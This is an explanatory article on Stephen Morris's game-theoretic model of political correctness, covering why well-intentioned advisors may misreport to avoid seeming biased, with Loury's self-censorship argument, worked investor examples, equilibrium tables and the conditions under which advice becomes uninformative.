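# Political correctness in advice: why honest advisors misreport to avoid looking biased

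## What does it mean for an honest advisor to fear looking biased?

Some economists use the term "political correctness" for what happens when an advisor withholds something useful, or says the opposite, because the truth is also what a prejudiced or self-interested person would say. The listener then decides without information that both of them wanted him to have. Using the term this way implies no judgement about which opinions are right, and the problem can affect any opinion that listeners associate with a group they distrust.

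In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris introduces the problem with a social scientist who advises a policy maker on race-based affirmative action. Neither is racist, but the scientist has concluded that the policy is an ill-conceived way to address racism. The policy maker thinks it very likely that she isn't racist, so he would take her objection seriously and adjust the policy. But he also knows that a racist would oppose affirmative action whatever the evidence, so her objection would make him think it more likely that she is racist. If she minds that enough, she will recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

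Advice in favour of the policy also loses its value. Suppose the scientist had concluded that affirmative action works and recommended it. A policy maker who understands her position knows that she would have recommended it whatever she had concluded, so he learns nothing from her recommendation. Her evidence is wasted whether it supports the policy or not. This happens even though she and the policy maker want the same thing, and it can happen even if no advisor is racist, as long as the policy maker cannot rule out that one is.

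Morris adds two cases in which the advisor fears a different political reputation. A public figure in the 1990s might have favoured the Clinton health plan but not wanted to seem keen on government intervention in general. A foreign policy analyst during the Cold War might have favoured better relations with Cuba but not wanted to seem soft on communism.

### The terms the argument needs

In game theory, a person's *type* is something she knows about herself that others cannot observe. The type that matters most here is what the advisor wants. A *good advisor* has the same preferences over the decision as the *decision maker*, the person who listens and acts. A *bad advisor* wants one particular decision whatever the facts. In another of Morris's illustrations, an investor is deciding how much to put into a risky asset, and his financial advisor may want him to do well or may have surplus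 stock of the asset to sell. "Good" and "bad" describe only the advisor's preferences. A bad advisor can be very well informed, and she will be right whenever the facts favour the decision she wants.

The decision maker cannot see the advisor's type, so he can only assign a probability to the advisor being good. This probability is his *prior* belief before the advisor speaks and his *posterior* belief afterwards. He uses *Bayes' rule* to get from one to the other. Here, that means working out what share of the advisors who would have said what he just heard are good.

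Suppose that of 100 social scientists, 90 are good and 10 are biased against affirmative action. Of the good ones, 27 conclude from their evidence that the policy is ill-conceived and 63 that it is sound. The biased ones oppose it regardless of the evidence. If all the good ones report honestly, there are 37 objectors, 27 of whom are good. The policy maker's prior belief that his advisor is good is 0.90. It falls to 27/37, or about 0.73, after an objection, and rises to 1 after a recommendation in favour, because no biased advisor would make one.

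In the theory, *reputation* means this probability that the advisor is good, which Morris writes as λ (lambda). In the example, the scientist who objects ends with a reputation of 0.73 and the one who approves ends with 1. The difference, 0.27, is her *reputational incentive* to approve. Averaged over all hundred advisors, the posterior belief is still 0.90, so the policy maker is no more suspicious of social scientists in general. He is more suspicious of those who object, though most of them are good. A reputation for being unbiased concerns what the advisor wants, unlike a reputation for competence, which concerns how accurate her information is.

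The scientist's advice is an instance of *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check when he hears them. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that such messages can be informative when the speaker's preferences vary with the truth in the same way as the listener's. In their example, an employer has one job that suits a person of high ability and another that suits a person of low ability. An applicant called Sally knows her own ability, but the employer does not. If Sally would be bored in a job below her and overwhelmed in a job above her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer believes her. If instead the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Morris's good advisor resembles the first Sally and his bad advisor the second,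 and the decision maker does not know which of them he is listening to.

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives three requirements for an equilibrium in cheap talk. The speaker's message must be the best one for her, given how the listener will respond. The listener's action must be the best one for him, given what he believes. After any message that speakers actually send, his belief must follow from their behaviour by Bayes' rule. It is an equilibrium for the first Sally to tell the truth and the employer to believe her. The word implies only stability, so an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

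Some equilibria are bad in this way. Suppose the employer ignores whatever Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job. With the payoffs Farrell and Rabin assign, that is his best choice at even odds. Sally may then as well say anything, and if what she says is unrelated to the truth, the employer is right to ignore her. This is a *babbling equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which messages carry no information and the listener disregards them. Every cheap talk game has one. In an *informative equilibrium*, messages change the decision.

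Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction for the first Sally, since people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other will not treat words as noise. They also remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. So a babbling equilibrium is not much cause for worry unless no informative equilibrium exists beside it. Morris claims that babbling can be the only equilibrium when the advisor cares enough about her reputation.

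### Loury's argument in three steps

Morris was formalising and altering an argument that the economist Glenn Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, had made in words. Loury treats political correctness as "an equilibrium pattern of expression and inference" within a community. Listeners attribute bad qualities to people who express themselves in a certain way, and speakers therefore avoid expressing themselves in that way. The core of it is a syllogism:

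1. The people most faithful to a community's values are, by and large, also the people who most want to remain in good standing with its other members.
2. The community has an established practice of excluding those who speak in ways that offend its values.
3. Therefore, when someone speaks offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about her views should think it more likely that she is not faithful to those values.

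The conclusion follows because exclusion hurts the faithful more than the unfaithful. Loyal members who doubt the common view on some point will often keep quiet, while members who never shared the group's values have less to lose by speaking out. The people who do speak out are disproportionately unfaithful, so listeners who suspect them are right on average, though they will be wrong about particular people.

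The pattern reinforces itself, because each honest objector who withdraws makes objecting more damaging for those who remain. Among the hundred social scientists above, 27 of the 37 objectors were good. If nine of those 27 fall silent, 18 of the remaining 28 objectors are good, so an objector's reputation is 0.64. If nine more fall silent, it drops to 9 out of 19, or 0.47.

Loury finds the process in the American campus debate of the 1980s over whether universities should sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. He thinks it plausible that the college presidents most committed to fighting racism were also the most troubled by student disapproval, so those who doubted the policy gave way early. Open resistance then came increasingly from administrators with no record of that commitment, and it became an accurate sign of indifference to the cause. He offers no measurements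 to support this reconstruction. He grants that some prominent opponents of divestment had solid liberal reputations, and he does not claim that the policy was wrong, only that universities often adopted it without properly studying its effects. He sees the same logic on the other side of politics in the congressional loyalty hearings of the 1940s and 1950s, when an anti-communist who cared about due process could find it wisest not to voice that concern.

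An honest objector could explain that she shares the community's values, but Loury argues that this explanation is itself suspect, because it shows that she knows how such remarks sound and is asking for an exemption. Morris reaches a similar result more simply, because a declaration of good intentions is also cheap talk, and a bad advisor would make it too.

The first step of the syllogism is the most open to challenge. Loury assumes that loyalty and the desire for good standing go together, but we can think of people who have one without the other. He himself mentions the economist Albert Hirschman's point that a willingness to dissent for the group's sake, even when it hurts the dissenter, may be the truest loyalty. If such people were common enough, offensive speech would be evidence of loyalty and the convention would break down. The second step takes the practice of punishing certain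 speech as given, so the argument can explain how a taboo persists but not why it applies to one statement rather than another.

### What Morris added

Morris derives which statements are offensive from a suspicion about what some advisors want, without assuming a prior taboo or that good people are more sociable than bad ones. If advice is to carry any information, the bad advisor must recommend her favoured decision more often than the good advisor does. Otherwise, recommending it would help her get the decision she wants without hurting her reputation, and she would do it every time. So recommending that decision must lower the speaker's reputation. Which statement is offensive depends on the suspicion, so a policy maker who worried about advisors with a private stake in affirmative action would think less of anyone who supported it.

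Morris also models the advisor's information about which policy is better. The decision maker chooses better the more of it he receives, so we can work out the loss from suppressing it. Both he and the good advisor are worse off, because she wants what he wants. Earlier models of reputation in advice assumed that a good advisor always tells the truth, so they left out this loss.

Morris argues that even a scientist who cares only about the public interest may misreport to avoid an unfair suspicion of racism. His scientist has no vanity and no career to protect. She shares the policy maker's preferences exactly, cares only about his present and future decisions, and expects to have valuable information about many of the later ones. If he comes to believe that she is racist, he will discount her advice on those too. She may therefore misreport today so that he will listen to her later, and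 the more good she expects to do with later advice, the stronger her reason to misreport. Morris does not doubt that people also guard their reputations for other reasons, such as salaries and elections.

Morris says his theory is narrower than Loury's. It covers an advisor, a decision maker and a known direction of suspicion, whereas Loury's covers any group that polices its members' beliefs. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a lecture at Stanford, Loury (2026) restates his own argument with an advisor facing an audience. Her choice depends on the chance that careful argument will persuade, and on how severe and lasting the penalty is if listeners misjudge her. Loury still assumes that the audience links certain conclusions with people of bad character. He also takes the chance of persuasion as given, whereas in Morris's model the weight of her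 words depends on what other advisors in her position would have said.

### Changed words and lost information

Morris distinguishes two meanings of "political correctness". In the harmless one, speakers change their vocabulary to avoid a bad impression, and listeners still understand them. Loury's example is a speaker who uses the currently approved names for ethnic groups, even when he would prefer others, because avoiding them would make him look intolerant. Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a worker, Sally, who could say "swordfish" to mean that her ability is high and "sauerkraut" to mean that it is low. She ends up in the right job as long as the employer knows the code.

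A code of this kind helps only when the words themselves arouse suspicion, but the social scientist's problem is the view itself. She could write that affirmative action "raises questions of implementation", but if the policy maker can work out that this means she opposes it, he can also infer what sort of person might oppose it. Vague wording therefore protects her only to the extent that he fails to decode it.

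Sometimes a statement informs only part of its audience. Loury describes politicians who use phrases that like-minded voters understand as intended and others take at face value.

In the harmful version, the information does not reach anyone. If 18 of the 27 honest objectors among the hundred social scientists recommend the policy instead of keeping quiet, then 81 of the hundred recommend it, and 18 of those 81 have evidence against it. Objections also become less reliable. When the good advisors were honest, 27 of 37 objections rested on evidence, and now 9 of 19 do.

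## Why would an advisor who wants the best decision misreport?

When a good advisor misreports, the decision maker makes a worse choice today, which bothers her as much as it bothers him. So she misreports only if protecting her reputation matters more to her than the harm to today's decision. Morris compares the two in a model with two decisions, one now and one later. His example of an investor and a financial advisor fits the model well because the investor can put more or less money into a risky asset.

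### The game

The *state* is 1 if the asset will do well and 0 if it will do badly. The two states are equally likely, and the investor knows nothing more. The advisor receives a signal, also 0 or 1, which matches the state with probability γ (gamma), a number strictly between one half and one. The signal is therefore informative, but she can be wrong even when she reports it honestly. She sends message 1 ("buy") or message 0 ("hold off"), and the investor chooses an action *a*, where a higher number means buying more. After seeing how the asset did, he revises his belief about her. The two then play the game once more with a new asset, state and signal.

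The investor's loss from each decision is the square of the distance between his action and the state, (a − state)². Under this rule his best action equals the probability he gives to state 1. If he thinks the asset has a 75% chance of doing well, he chooses 0.75, so we can read his beliefs off his actions. Over the two periods his payoff is

−x₁(a₁ − state₁)² − x₂(a₂ − state₂)²

where x₁ and x₂ are positive weights for how much each decision matters. The good advisor has exactly this payoff too. The bad advisor wants the investor to buy as much as possible whatever the state, so her payoff is y₁a₁ + y₂a₂, with weights of her own.

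Morris gives other examples that fit the same model. In one, a personnel officer divides a salary budget between a man and a woman on the advice of a supervisor who may be sexist. In another, a journal editor decides how warmly to answer an author on the advice of a referee who may have an ideological stake in the paper.

The rest of this section uses one example. The signal is correct with probability γ = 3/4, the investor initially believes the advisor is good with probability λ = 1/2, and x₂, y₁ and y₂ all equal 1. Only x₁, the importance of today's decision to the investor and the good advisor, varies. Morris plots curves for parameters like these but gives few numbers, so the figures below are calculated from his formulas.

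### The second decision

Morris solves the game backwards. The second decision is the last, so neither advisor has a reputation to protect and each pursues what she wants. If the investor buys more after "buy" than after "hold off", the bad advisor will say "buy" whatever her signal. The good advisor will report her signal truthfully, because doing so moves the investor towards the action she thinks best.

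The investor knows all this. When he hears "hold off", he can be certain that the advisor is good and that her signal was 0, so he chooses 1 − γ, or 0.25 in the example. When he hears "buy", he may be listening to a good advisor with a favourable signal or to a bad one with any signal at all. Bayes' rule gives him an action of

(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is now the advisor's reputation as the second period begins. If he is sure that she is good, this is γ, and he takes her signal at full value. If he is sure that she is bad, it is one half, and he ignores her.

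Reputation therefore determines how far "buy" will move him. The bad advisor gains from a better reputation because it gets her a higher action. The good advisor gains because the investor makes fuller use of information she wants him to have. Her expected loss from the second decision simplifies to x₂ times

γ(1 − γ) + ½(γ − action after "buy")²

The first term comes from the noise in her signals and remains whatever her reputation. The second arises because the investor discounts "buy", which she will say half the time, and it approaches zero as her reputation approaches 1.

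| Advisor's reputation entering period 2 | Investor's action after "buy" | Good advisor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.219 |
| 1/5 | 0.528 | 0.212 |
| 3/7 | 0.568 | 0.204 |
| 1/2 | 0.583 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.188 |

Raising the investor's belief that the advisor is good from one half to certainty increases her influence twice as much as raising it from zero to one half. But the good advisor's loss varies little over the whole range, and is only 0.031 higher when the investor is certain that she is bad than when he is certain that she is good.

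This assumes that the advisor and the decision maker will play the informative equilibrium in the second period. If they expected the advisor's second-period message to carry no information, reputation would have no value, and the good advisor would have no reason to misreport in the first period.

### The first decision, if the good advisor is honest

Suppose the good advisor reports truthfully in the first period. To check whether she would want to, we need to know how each message affects her reputation, which depends on what the bad advisor says.

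The bad advisor cannot also be truthful, because saying "buy" would then not hurt her reputation and she would say it every time. For the same reason, she must say it more often than the good advisor. Morris shows that she always says "buy" when her signal is 1, and says it with some positive probability ν (nu) when her signal is 0.

The investor judges the advisor after he has heard her message and seen how the asset did, so there are four combinations of message and outcome. Bayes' rule gives her new reputation in each. In the example, ν turns out to be 1, as explained below.

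| Message | State | Advisor's new reputation | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "buy" | 1 (she was right) | λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]) | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| "buy" | 0 (she was wrong) | λ(1 − γ) / (λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)[1 − γ + γν]) | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| "hold off" | 1 (she was wrong) | λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)) | 1 |
| "hold off" | 0 (she was right) | λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)) | 1 |

We can check the example by counting 80 advisors, 40 good and 40 bad. If the asset does well, 30 good advisors had the right signal and said "buy". All 40 bad advisors also said "buy", so 30 of the 70 who said it are good. If the asset does badly, 10 good advisors had the wrong signal and said "buy" along with the 40 bad ones, so 10 of those 50 are good. In both cases, everyone who said "hold off" is good.

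The advisor began with a reputation of 0.50. If she says "buy" and the asset does well, her reputation falls to 0.43, even though her advice was honest and correct. This happens because a bad advisor always says "buy", while a good advisor says it only three times in four when the asset is going to do well. A correct "buy" is therefore slight evidence of bias. An incorrect one is much stronger evidence, so accuracy helps her, but not enough to restore her reputation to 0.50. Morris points out that even an advisor who knew for certain that the state was 1 would improve her reputation by announcing 0.

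An advisor can wrongly say "hold off" without hurting her reputation. Cho (2006), in *Multiple Advisors with Reputation*, gives the example of a patient who knows that some doctors push surgery on everyone. A good doctor who sees signs that he needs surgery may recommend medicine instead, to avoid looking like one of them. If he later turns out to need the operation, he will assume that she honestly misread the signs, a mistake that a surgery-pushing doctor would be unlikely to make. If doctors never misread the signs, he would know that she had lied.

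The bad advisor in the example always says "buy", even when her signal is 0. With that signal, saying "buy" gets her an action of 0.583 today and "hold off" gets her 0.25, so she gains 0.333 by lying. Tomorrow she would get an action of 0.75 with a perfect reputation but about 0.538 on average with the damaged one, so she loses 0.212. She lies because she weights the two periods equally and the gain is larger than the loss.

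### When honesty is worth its price

If the good advisor's signal is 0, she has no dilemma. Saying "hold off" is honest, leads the investor to the right action, and raises her reputation.

If her signal is 1, the two motives conflict. She thinks the asset has a 75% chance of doing well, so she would like the investor to choose 0.75. If she says "buy", he chooses only 0.583 because he allows for the chance that she is biased. If she says "hold off", he chooses 0.25. The squared distance from 0.75 is 1/36 for "buy" and 1/4 for "hold off", so she gains the difference, 2/9, multiplied by x₁, from reporting honestly.

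She weighs this against the effect of honesty on the second period. If she is honest, she will enter that period with a reputation of 3/7 with probability 3/4 and 1/5 with probability 1/4. From the first table, her expected loss in that period is then 0.206, compared with 0.188 if she says "hold off" and keeps a perfect reputation. Honesty therefore raises her expected second-period loss by 0.0186.

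She tells the truth if (2/9)x₁ is at least 0.0186, that is, if x₁ is at least 91/1089, or about 0.084. Since x₂ is 1, the later decision has to matter about twelve times as much as the present one before honesty fails. (Morris's text describes this cutoff as the highest value of x₁ at which the good advisor can be truthful, but his formula gives the lowest.)

The ratio is as large as twelve mostly because today's misreport moves the investor the wrong way, from 0.583 down to 0.25, when the advisor wanted 0.75. A damaged reputation tomorrow only makes him respond less than he should to one message. With squared losses, the first error counts for much more.

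Reputation can be worth at most ½(γ − ½)² times x₂ in the second period, which is the difference between having a perfect reputation and having none. Honesty today is worth at least 3(γ − ½)² times x₁. Honesty is worth at least as much as reputation whenever x₁ is at least a sixth of x₂. So for any signal accuracy and any starting reputation, a truthful equilibrium exists whenever the later decision is at most six times as important as the present one.

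How close she comes to that limit depends on how much the investor trusted her to begin with:

| Starting reputation | After "buy", if right | After "buy", if wrong | Smallest x₁ for honesty | How much more the later decision must matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.151 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.084 | 12 times |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 84 times |

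In this example, the least trusted advisors have the strongest reason to misreport. An advisor the investor already trusts loses little reputation by saying "buy", particularly if the asset does well. An advisor he distrusts has almost no reputation to lose by saying "buy", but saying "hold off" would clear her of suspicion completely. The investor also heavily discounts her "buy" today, so withholding it does less harm. Morris confirms that the pattern holds in general at the two extremes, with the cutoff falling to zero as reputation approaches 1 and approaching a positive constant as reputation approaches 0.

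Whether a ratio of six or twelve is realistic depends on what the second period stands for. Morris's social scientist expects to advise on many later policies, and a dozen equally important ones would add up to such a weight. The comparison is loose because her reputation would keep changing over those decisions and she could rebuild it. Honesty also fails at a lower ratio if she wants a good reputation to help her salary or win an election as well as to have influence. The rest of the argument about the first period does not depend on her reasons, because Morris proves his results for any advisor who prefers a better reputation to a worse one.

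### A bad advisor who plans ahead

So far the bad advisor has cared equally about the two decisions and has lied every time. Suppose instead that she cares ten times as much about the later one, so that y₁ = 1/10 while y₂ stays at 1. If she lied every time, she would gain 0.033 and lose 0.212. But if she always told the truth, saying "buy" would not hurt her reputation, so she would go back to lying. In equilibrium she lies just often enough to make the gain and the loss equal. With λ = 1/2, she says "buy" about 29% of the time when her signal is 0.

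This makes "hold off" weaker evidence of good intentions, because many bad advisors now say it too. Saying "hold off" raises the advisor's reputation from 0.50 to only 0.58, instead of to 1. Saying "buy" does less damage, leaving her at 0.48 if she was right and 0.35 if she was wrong. The good advisor therefore gains less by misreporting, and the smallest x₁ at which she stays honest drops from 0.084 to about 0.02. The later decision would now have to matter nearly fifty times as much as the present one to make her misreport. So a bad advisor who hides her bias makes it easier for the good advisor to stay honest.

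How often the bad advisor lies depends on her starting reputation. With the same weights, she lies on about 68% of her 0 signals if her reputation is 0.1, 29% if it is in the middle, and about 43% if it is 0.9. Morris explains that when her reputation is very low or very high, a single report will hardly change it, so she has little reason to give up a gain today. When the investor is unsure about her, she lies less in order to build her reputation.

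### What every informative equilibrium has in common

The argument so far assumed a good advisor who always tells the truth. There are also informative equilibria in which she sometimes suppresses a signal of 1. Morris's Proposition 1 covers all of them. In any informative equilibrium:

1. The good advisor always says 0 when her signal is 0, and says 1 at least some of the time when her signal is 1.
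2. The bad advisor says 1 more often than the good advisor does.
3. Saying 0 raises the speaker's reputation and saying 1 lowers it, whatever the state turns out to be. Among those who said 0, the ones who were wrong end up with a reputation at least as high as the ones who were right. Among those who said 1, the ones who were right end up at least as high as the ones who were wrong.

Morris's proof has nine steps, but its main argument is short. Suppose saying 1 did not hurt the advisor's reputation in either state. The bad advisor, who wants a high action, would then always say 1. Only a good advisor would ever say 0, so saying 0 would be better for reputation than saying 1, which contradicts the supposition. The contradiction is avoided only if the good advisor also always says 1, and then the messages carry no information. Most of the rest of the proof rules out the mixed cases, where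 saying 1 helps reputation in one state and hurts it in the other.

The first property follows because saying 0 is better for reputation. A good advisor with a signal of 0 has no reason to say 1, since both her signal and her reputation favor 0. A good advisor with a signal of 1 must also sometimes say 1. Suppose she never did. Then only bad advisors would say 1, and saying it would reveal the speaker as bad. For 1 to still be evidence about the state, bad advisors would have to say it more often after a signal of 1 than after a signal of 0. But a bad advisor with a signal of 1 expects state 1, and in that state a false 0 would make her look especially good, since good advisors would be making the same mistake. She would then have more reason to say 0 after a signal of 1 than after a signal of 0, so bad advisors would not say 1 in the pattern needed to make it informative.

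This also excludes the case in which good advisors always say 0 and bad advisors always say 1. If the message revealed only the advisor's type, the decision maker would learn nothing about the state and would choose one half after either message. Bad advisors would then hurt their reputation by saying 1 without changing the decision, so they would switch to 0. Squintani lists this case as possible in *Political Economy Theory and Experiments*, though his own statement of the proposition rules it out.

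The first property means that a good advisor misreports only away from the suspected bias. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, show that this holds for a wider range of payoffs, even with a third type of advisor who always tells the truth. Their proof covers any two-period version of the game. With two periods, the advisor has only one chance to build a reputation, and the good and bad types want the same reputation, so a good advisor has nothing to gain by falsely taking the suspected side.

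### Why the average decision stays where it was

In Morris's model, investors don't buy too little overall, even if good advisors sometimes say "hold off" when they should say "buy". The investor's action equals his belief that the asset will do well. By Bayes' rule, his beliefs, averaged over everything the advisor might say, must equal his starting belief. The same property kept the average reputation of the hundred social scientists at 0.90. The investor's starting belief is one half, so his average action is one half in every equilibrium.

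An equilibrium in which the good advisor sometimes misreports shows how this happens. The example is as before, with y₁ back at 1, but x₁ is now about 0.143, so the later decision matters about seven times as much as the present one. Full honesty is an equilibrium at these weights, since 0.143 is above the cutoff. In another equilibrium, the good advisor says "buy" on only four out of five of her signals of 1. The investor knows that some advisors who say "hold off" have favourable signals, so he cuts back less when he hears it, choosing 0.333 instead of 0.25. Misreporting therefore does less harm than it would if he fully believed "hold off", and the good advisor is exactly indifferent between reporting a signal of 1 and suppressing it.

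What changes is how closely his decisions follow the facts:

| | Average action if the asset will do well | Average action if it will do badly | Overall average | Investor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor certainly good, and honest | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| Advisor perhaps bad, good ones honest | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.5 | 0.229 |
| Advisor perhaps bad, good ones suppress a fifth of their 1s | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.238 |
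| Babbling | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 |

Most of the damage in the second row comes from the bad advisors, whose "buy" makes an honest "buy" less credible. The change from the second row to the third is the political correctness effect. It is small here because the good advisors suppress only a fifth of their favourable signals, but it also pushes the investor towards buying the same amount whatever the truth is. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the last row is the only equilibrium.

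The investor's average action is unbiased only if he knows how often advisors misreport. Suppose good advisors suppress a fifth of their favourable signals but he thinks they are honest, so he still chooses 0.583 after "buy" and 0.25 after "hold off". His average action is then about 0.483, so he buys too little. Decisions that lean one way on average are therefore a sign of political correctness only when decision makers don't allow for it. When they do, the sign is that their decisions respond too weakly to the facts.

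## When does all the information disappear?

Babbling is an equilibrium whatever the weights on the two decisions. It is the only equilibrium when the good advisor cares too little about today's decision compared with her reputation. Morris's Proposition 2 makes this precise. Let x = x₁/x₂ be the weight of today's decision relative to the later one for the good advisor and the decision maker, and let y = y₁/y₂ be the same ratio for the bad advisor. For any starting reputation λ strictly between 0 and 1 and any positive y, there are two cutoffs for x, and the lower one is above zero and no higher than the upper one.

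- If x is at or below the lower cutoff, every equilibrium is babbling.
- An equilibrium in which the good advisor always reports her signal exists if and only if x is at or above the upper cutoff.

The upper cutoff is the 0.084 found above for the investor and his financial advisor. Between the two cutoffs the good advisor cannot be fully honest, so in any informative equilibrium she sometimes says "hold off" on a favourable signal. The proposition does not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists, and in the investor example (γ = 3/4, λ = 1/2, y = 1) none does. Checking every pattern of behaviour that Proposition 1 allows shows that partial honesty requires a higher x than full honesty. For example, the good advisor could suppress a fifth of her favourable signals at x = 0.143. So the good advisor can be completely honest at x = 0.085, but the investor learns nothing at x = 0.083.

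Morris's formula for the lower cutoff gives about 0.0014 in this example, which guarantees babbling only once the later decision matters about 700 times as much as today's. Honest advice already fails when the later decision matters twelve times as much. The formula is so conservative because Morris needed only to show that some positive cutoff exists.

Both cutoffs fall to zero as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.9 the later decision had to matter 84 times as much as today's before honesty failed, and at 0.99 it has to matter more than 4,000 times as much. Both cutoffs also fall to zero as y does, because a bad advisor who hardly cares about today's decision hides her bias almost completely. Once y is large enough, the bad advisor always says "buy", and raising y further has no effect.

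### Why no informative equilibrium survives

Morris proves the first part by contradiction. Suppose today's decision hardly matters to the good advisor, but the messages still carry information. By Proposition 1, she says "buy" at least some of the time when her signal is favourable, so the harm "buy" does to her reputation cannot exceed what honesty gains her today. That gain is tiny, so the harm is too. Also by Proposition 1, "hold off" raises her reputation and "buy" lowers it, however the asset turns out. Her reputation must therefore stay close to where it started in all four combinations of message and outcome. Under Bayes' rule this can happen only if good and bad advisors send each message almost equally often, whether the asset does well or badly.

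Good advisors say "buy" only on a favourable signal, so even when the asset will do well they say it at most three times in four. Bad advisors who talk almost like them therefore cannot say it every time. "Buy" is still good evidence about the asset, because good advisors say it three times as often before a success as before a failure, and bad advisors nearly match them. Morris shows that hearing "buy" must raise the investor's belief in success to at least γ/(γ + ½), which is 0.6 here, while "hold off" leaves it at one half or lower. Whatever her signal, a bad advisor can get at least 0.1 more buying by saying "buy", with only tiny harm to her reputation. So she will say it every time, which contradicts the assumption that she talks almost like a good advisor.

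So if "buy" carries information, saying it must damage the speaker's reputation by at least some minimum amount, and a good advisor with little at stake today won't accept that damage.

### Why a stronger wish to look good defeats itself

In this model, when good advisors care enough about their reputations, the investor can't tell them apart from bad ones. A false "hold off" harms a good advisor only to the extent that the investor believes it, and the investor believes it less the more often good advisors say it falsely.

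The table shows this for the investor example as good advisors report a smaller and smaller share of their favourable signals. It assumes that bad advisors always say "buy". The last two columns apply to a good advisor with a favourable signal.

| Favourable signals that good advisors report | Action after "buy" | Action after "hold off" | Cost today of a false "hold off" (times x₁) | Gain from it in the later decision |
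|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.0186 |
| Four in five | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.142 | 0.0203 |
| Three in five | 0.558 | 0.393 | 0.091 | 0.0224 |
| Two in five | 0.542 | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.0248 |

Suppose x₁ = 0.08, slightly below the cutoff. If all good advisors are honest, a false "hold off" lowers one advisor's payoff by 0.0178 today and raises it by 0.0186 later, so she sends it. If good advisors in general start doing this, the loss falls to 0.011, then to 0.007 and 0.004, while the gain rises because a smaller share of the people who say "buy" are good. Honesty therefore never becomes worthwhile again.

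Bad advisors then change their behaviour too. When good advisors were honest, a bad advisor with an unfavourable signal got 0.333 more buying today by saying "buy" and lost 0.212 tomorrow. When good advisors report only three in five favourable signals, she gets 0.165 more today and loses 0.225 tomorrow, so she prefers to say "hold off". Once bad advisors say it, "hold off" no longer shows that the speaker is good, and babbling is the only remaining stable pattern.

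In most models of costly signalling, caring more about looking good makes it easier for good types to distinguish themselves from bad ones, because the sender's loss from sending a signal does not depend on what the audience believes. For comparison, Morris supposes that the decision maker delegates the decision to the advisor. A good advisor can then choose an action low enough that a bad advisor would not want to copy it, as long as low actions hurt the bad advisor more than the good one.

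In the investor example, suppose the investor lets the advisor place the money herself, anywhere from 0 to 1, and sees what she does. The second decision works as before, and today's decision matters half as much to a bad advisor as the second one. The investor buys 0.25 more tomorrow if certain that the advisor is good than if certain that she is bad. To gain that 0.25, a bad advisor would cut today's investment from 1 to 0.5, but no further. So if good advisors never invest more than 0.5, bad advisors have no reason to imitate them.

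A good advisor with a favourable signal thinks 0.75 is the right investment, so investing only 0.5 gives her a loss of x₁/16. It also makes her second-period loss 0.031 lower than if the investor took her for a bad advisor, so she will invest 0.5 whenever x₁ is at most 0.5. She invests too little, but the investor learns that she is good. This behaviour is easier to sustain when today's decision matters less to her, whereas in the advice game all information disappears when that decision matters little.

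### Is the loss small when it happens?

Morris notes that babbling is certain only when today's decision matters little compared with the later one. He concludes that concern for reputation does its damage where losing the advice matters least. In the example, honest advice lowers the investor's expected loss today from 0.250 to 0.229, so it is worth 0.021 times x₁. If x₁ is just under 0.084, the lost advice is worth less than 0.002, under 1% of the investor's expected loss on the later decision.

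But this is a claim about relative importance, so a policy can be minor compared with all the policies that follow it and still affect many people.

The claim is also weaker when the advisor wants a good reputation for reasons of her own, such as winning an election, getting a raise or keeping a client. Proposition 2 still holds, but x then measures how much the decision matters to the advisor relative to her career, rather than how much it matters to the decision maker.

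Suppose the advisor's pay rises in proportion to her reputation, and bad advisors still say "buy" every time. An honest "buy" leaves her with an expected reputation of 0.37, and a false "hold off" gives her 1. She will misreport if moving from a reputation of 0 to 1 is worth more to her than about a third of the harm she sees in today's worst mistake, buying nothing of an asset that does well. If she feels that harm only a tenth as strongly as the investor does, she will misreport if the move is worth more to her than about a thirtieth of his loss. His loss has no upper limit in this case, because his stake doesn't affect her choice. Morris's reassurance therefore holds for an advisor who values reputation only for future influence and cares about every decision as much as the decision maker does, but not for one who fears for her job.

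In a footnote to an early draft, Morris (1997) suggested that the result might explain why people report so much political correctness in universities. He linked it to the old joke that academic disputes are so heated because so little is at stake. On the argument above, the joke gives only part of the explanation. The stakes of a seminar dispute may be low, but a scholar's standing among her colleagues can matter a great deal to her, and her evidence may matter to people outside the seminar.

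### Does a longer relationship help?

The two-period model may exaggerate the problem, because the advisor has only one chance to build a reputation. Morris says a longer relationship has mixed effects. An honest advisor has time to earn trust, but when many decisions remain, lying about one of them to earn trust sooner does comparatively little harm.

In an appendix, he analyses a version of the game that repeats forever, in which the importance of the decision varies randomly from period to period and everyone discounts the future. He considers equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the advisor's current reputation and the importance of the current decision, and in which both types of advisor are better off with a better reputation. The second condition rules out some equilibria, because a good advisor may prefer a lower reputation if a bad advisor lies much more often as her reputation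 improves.

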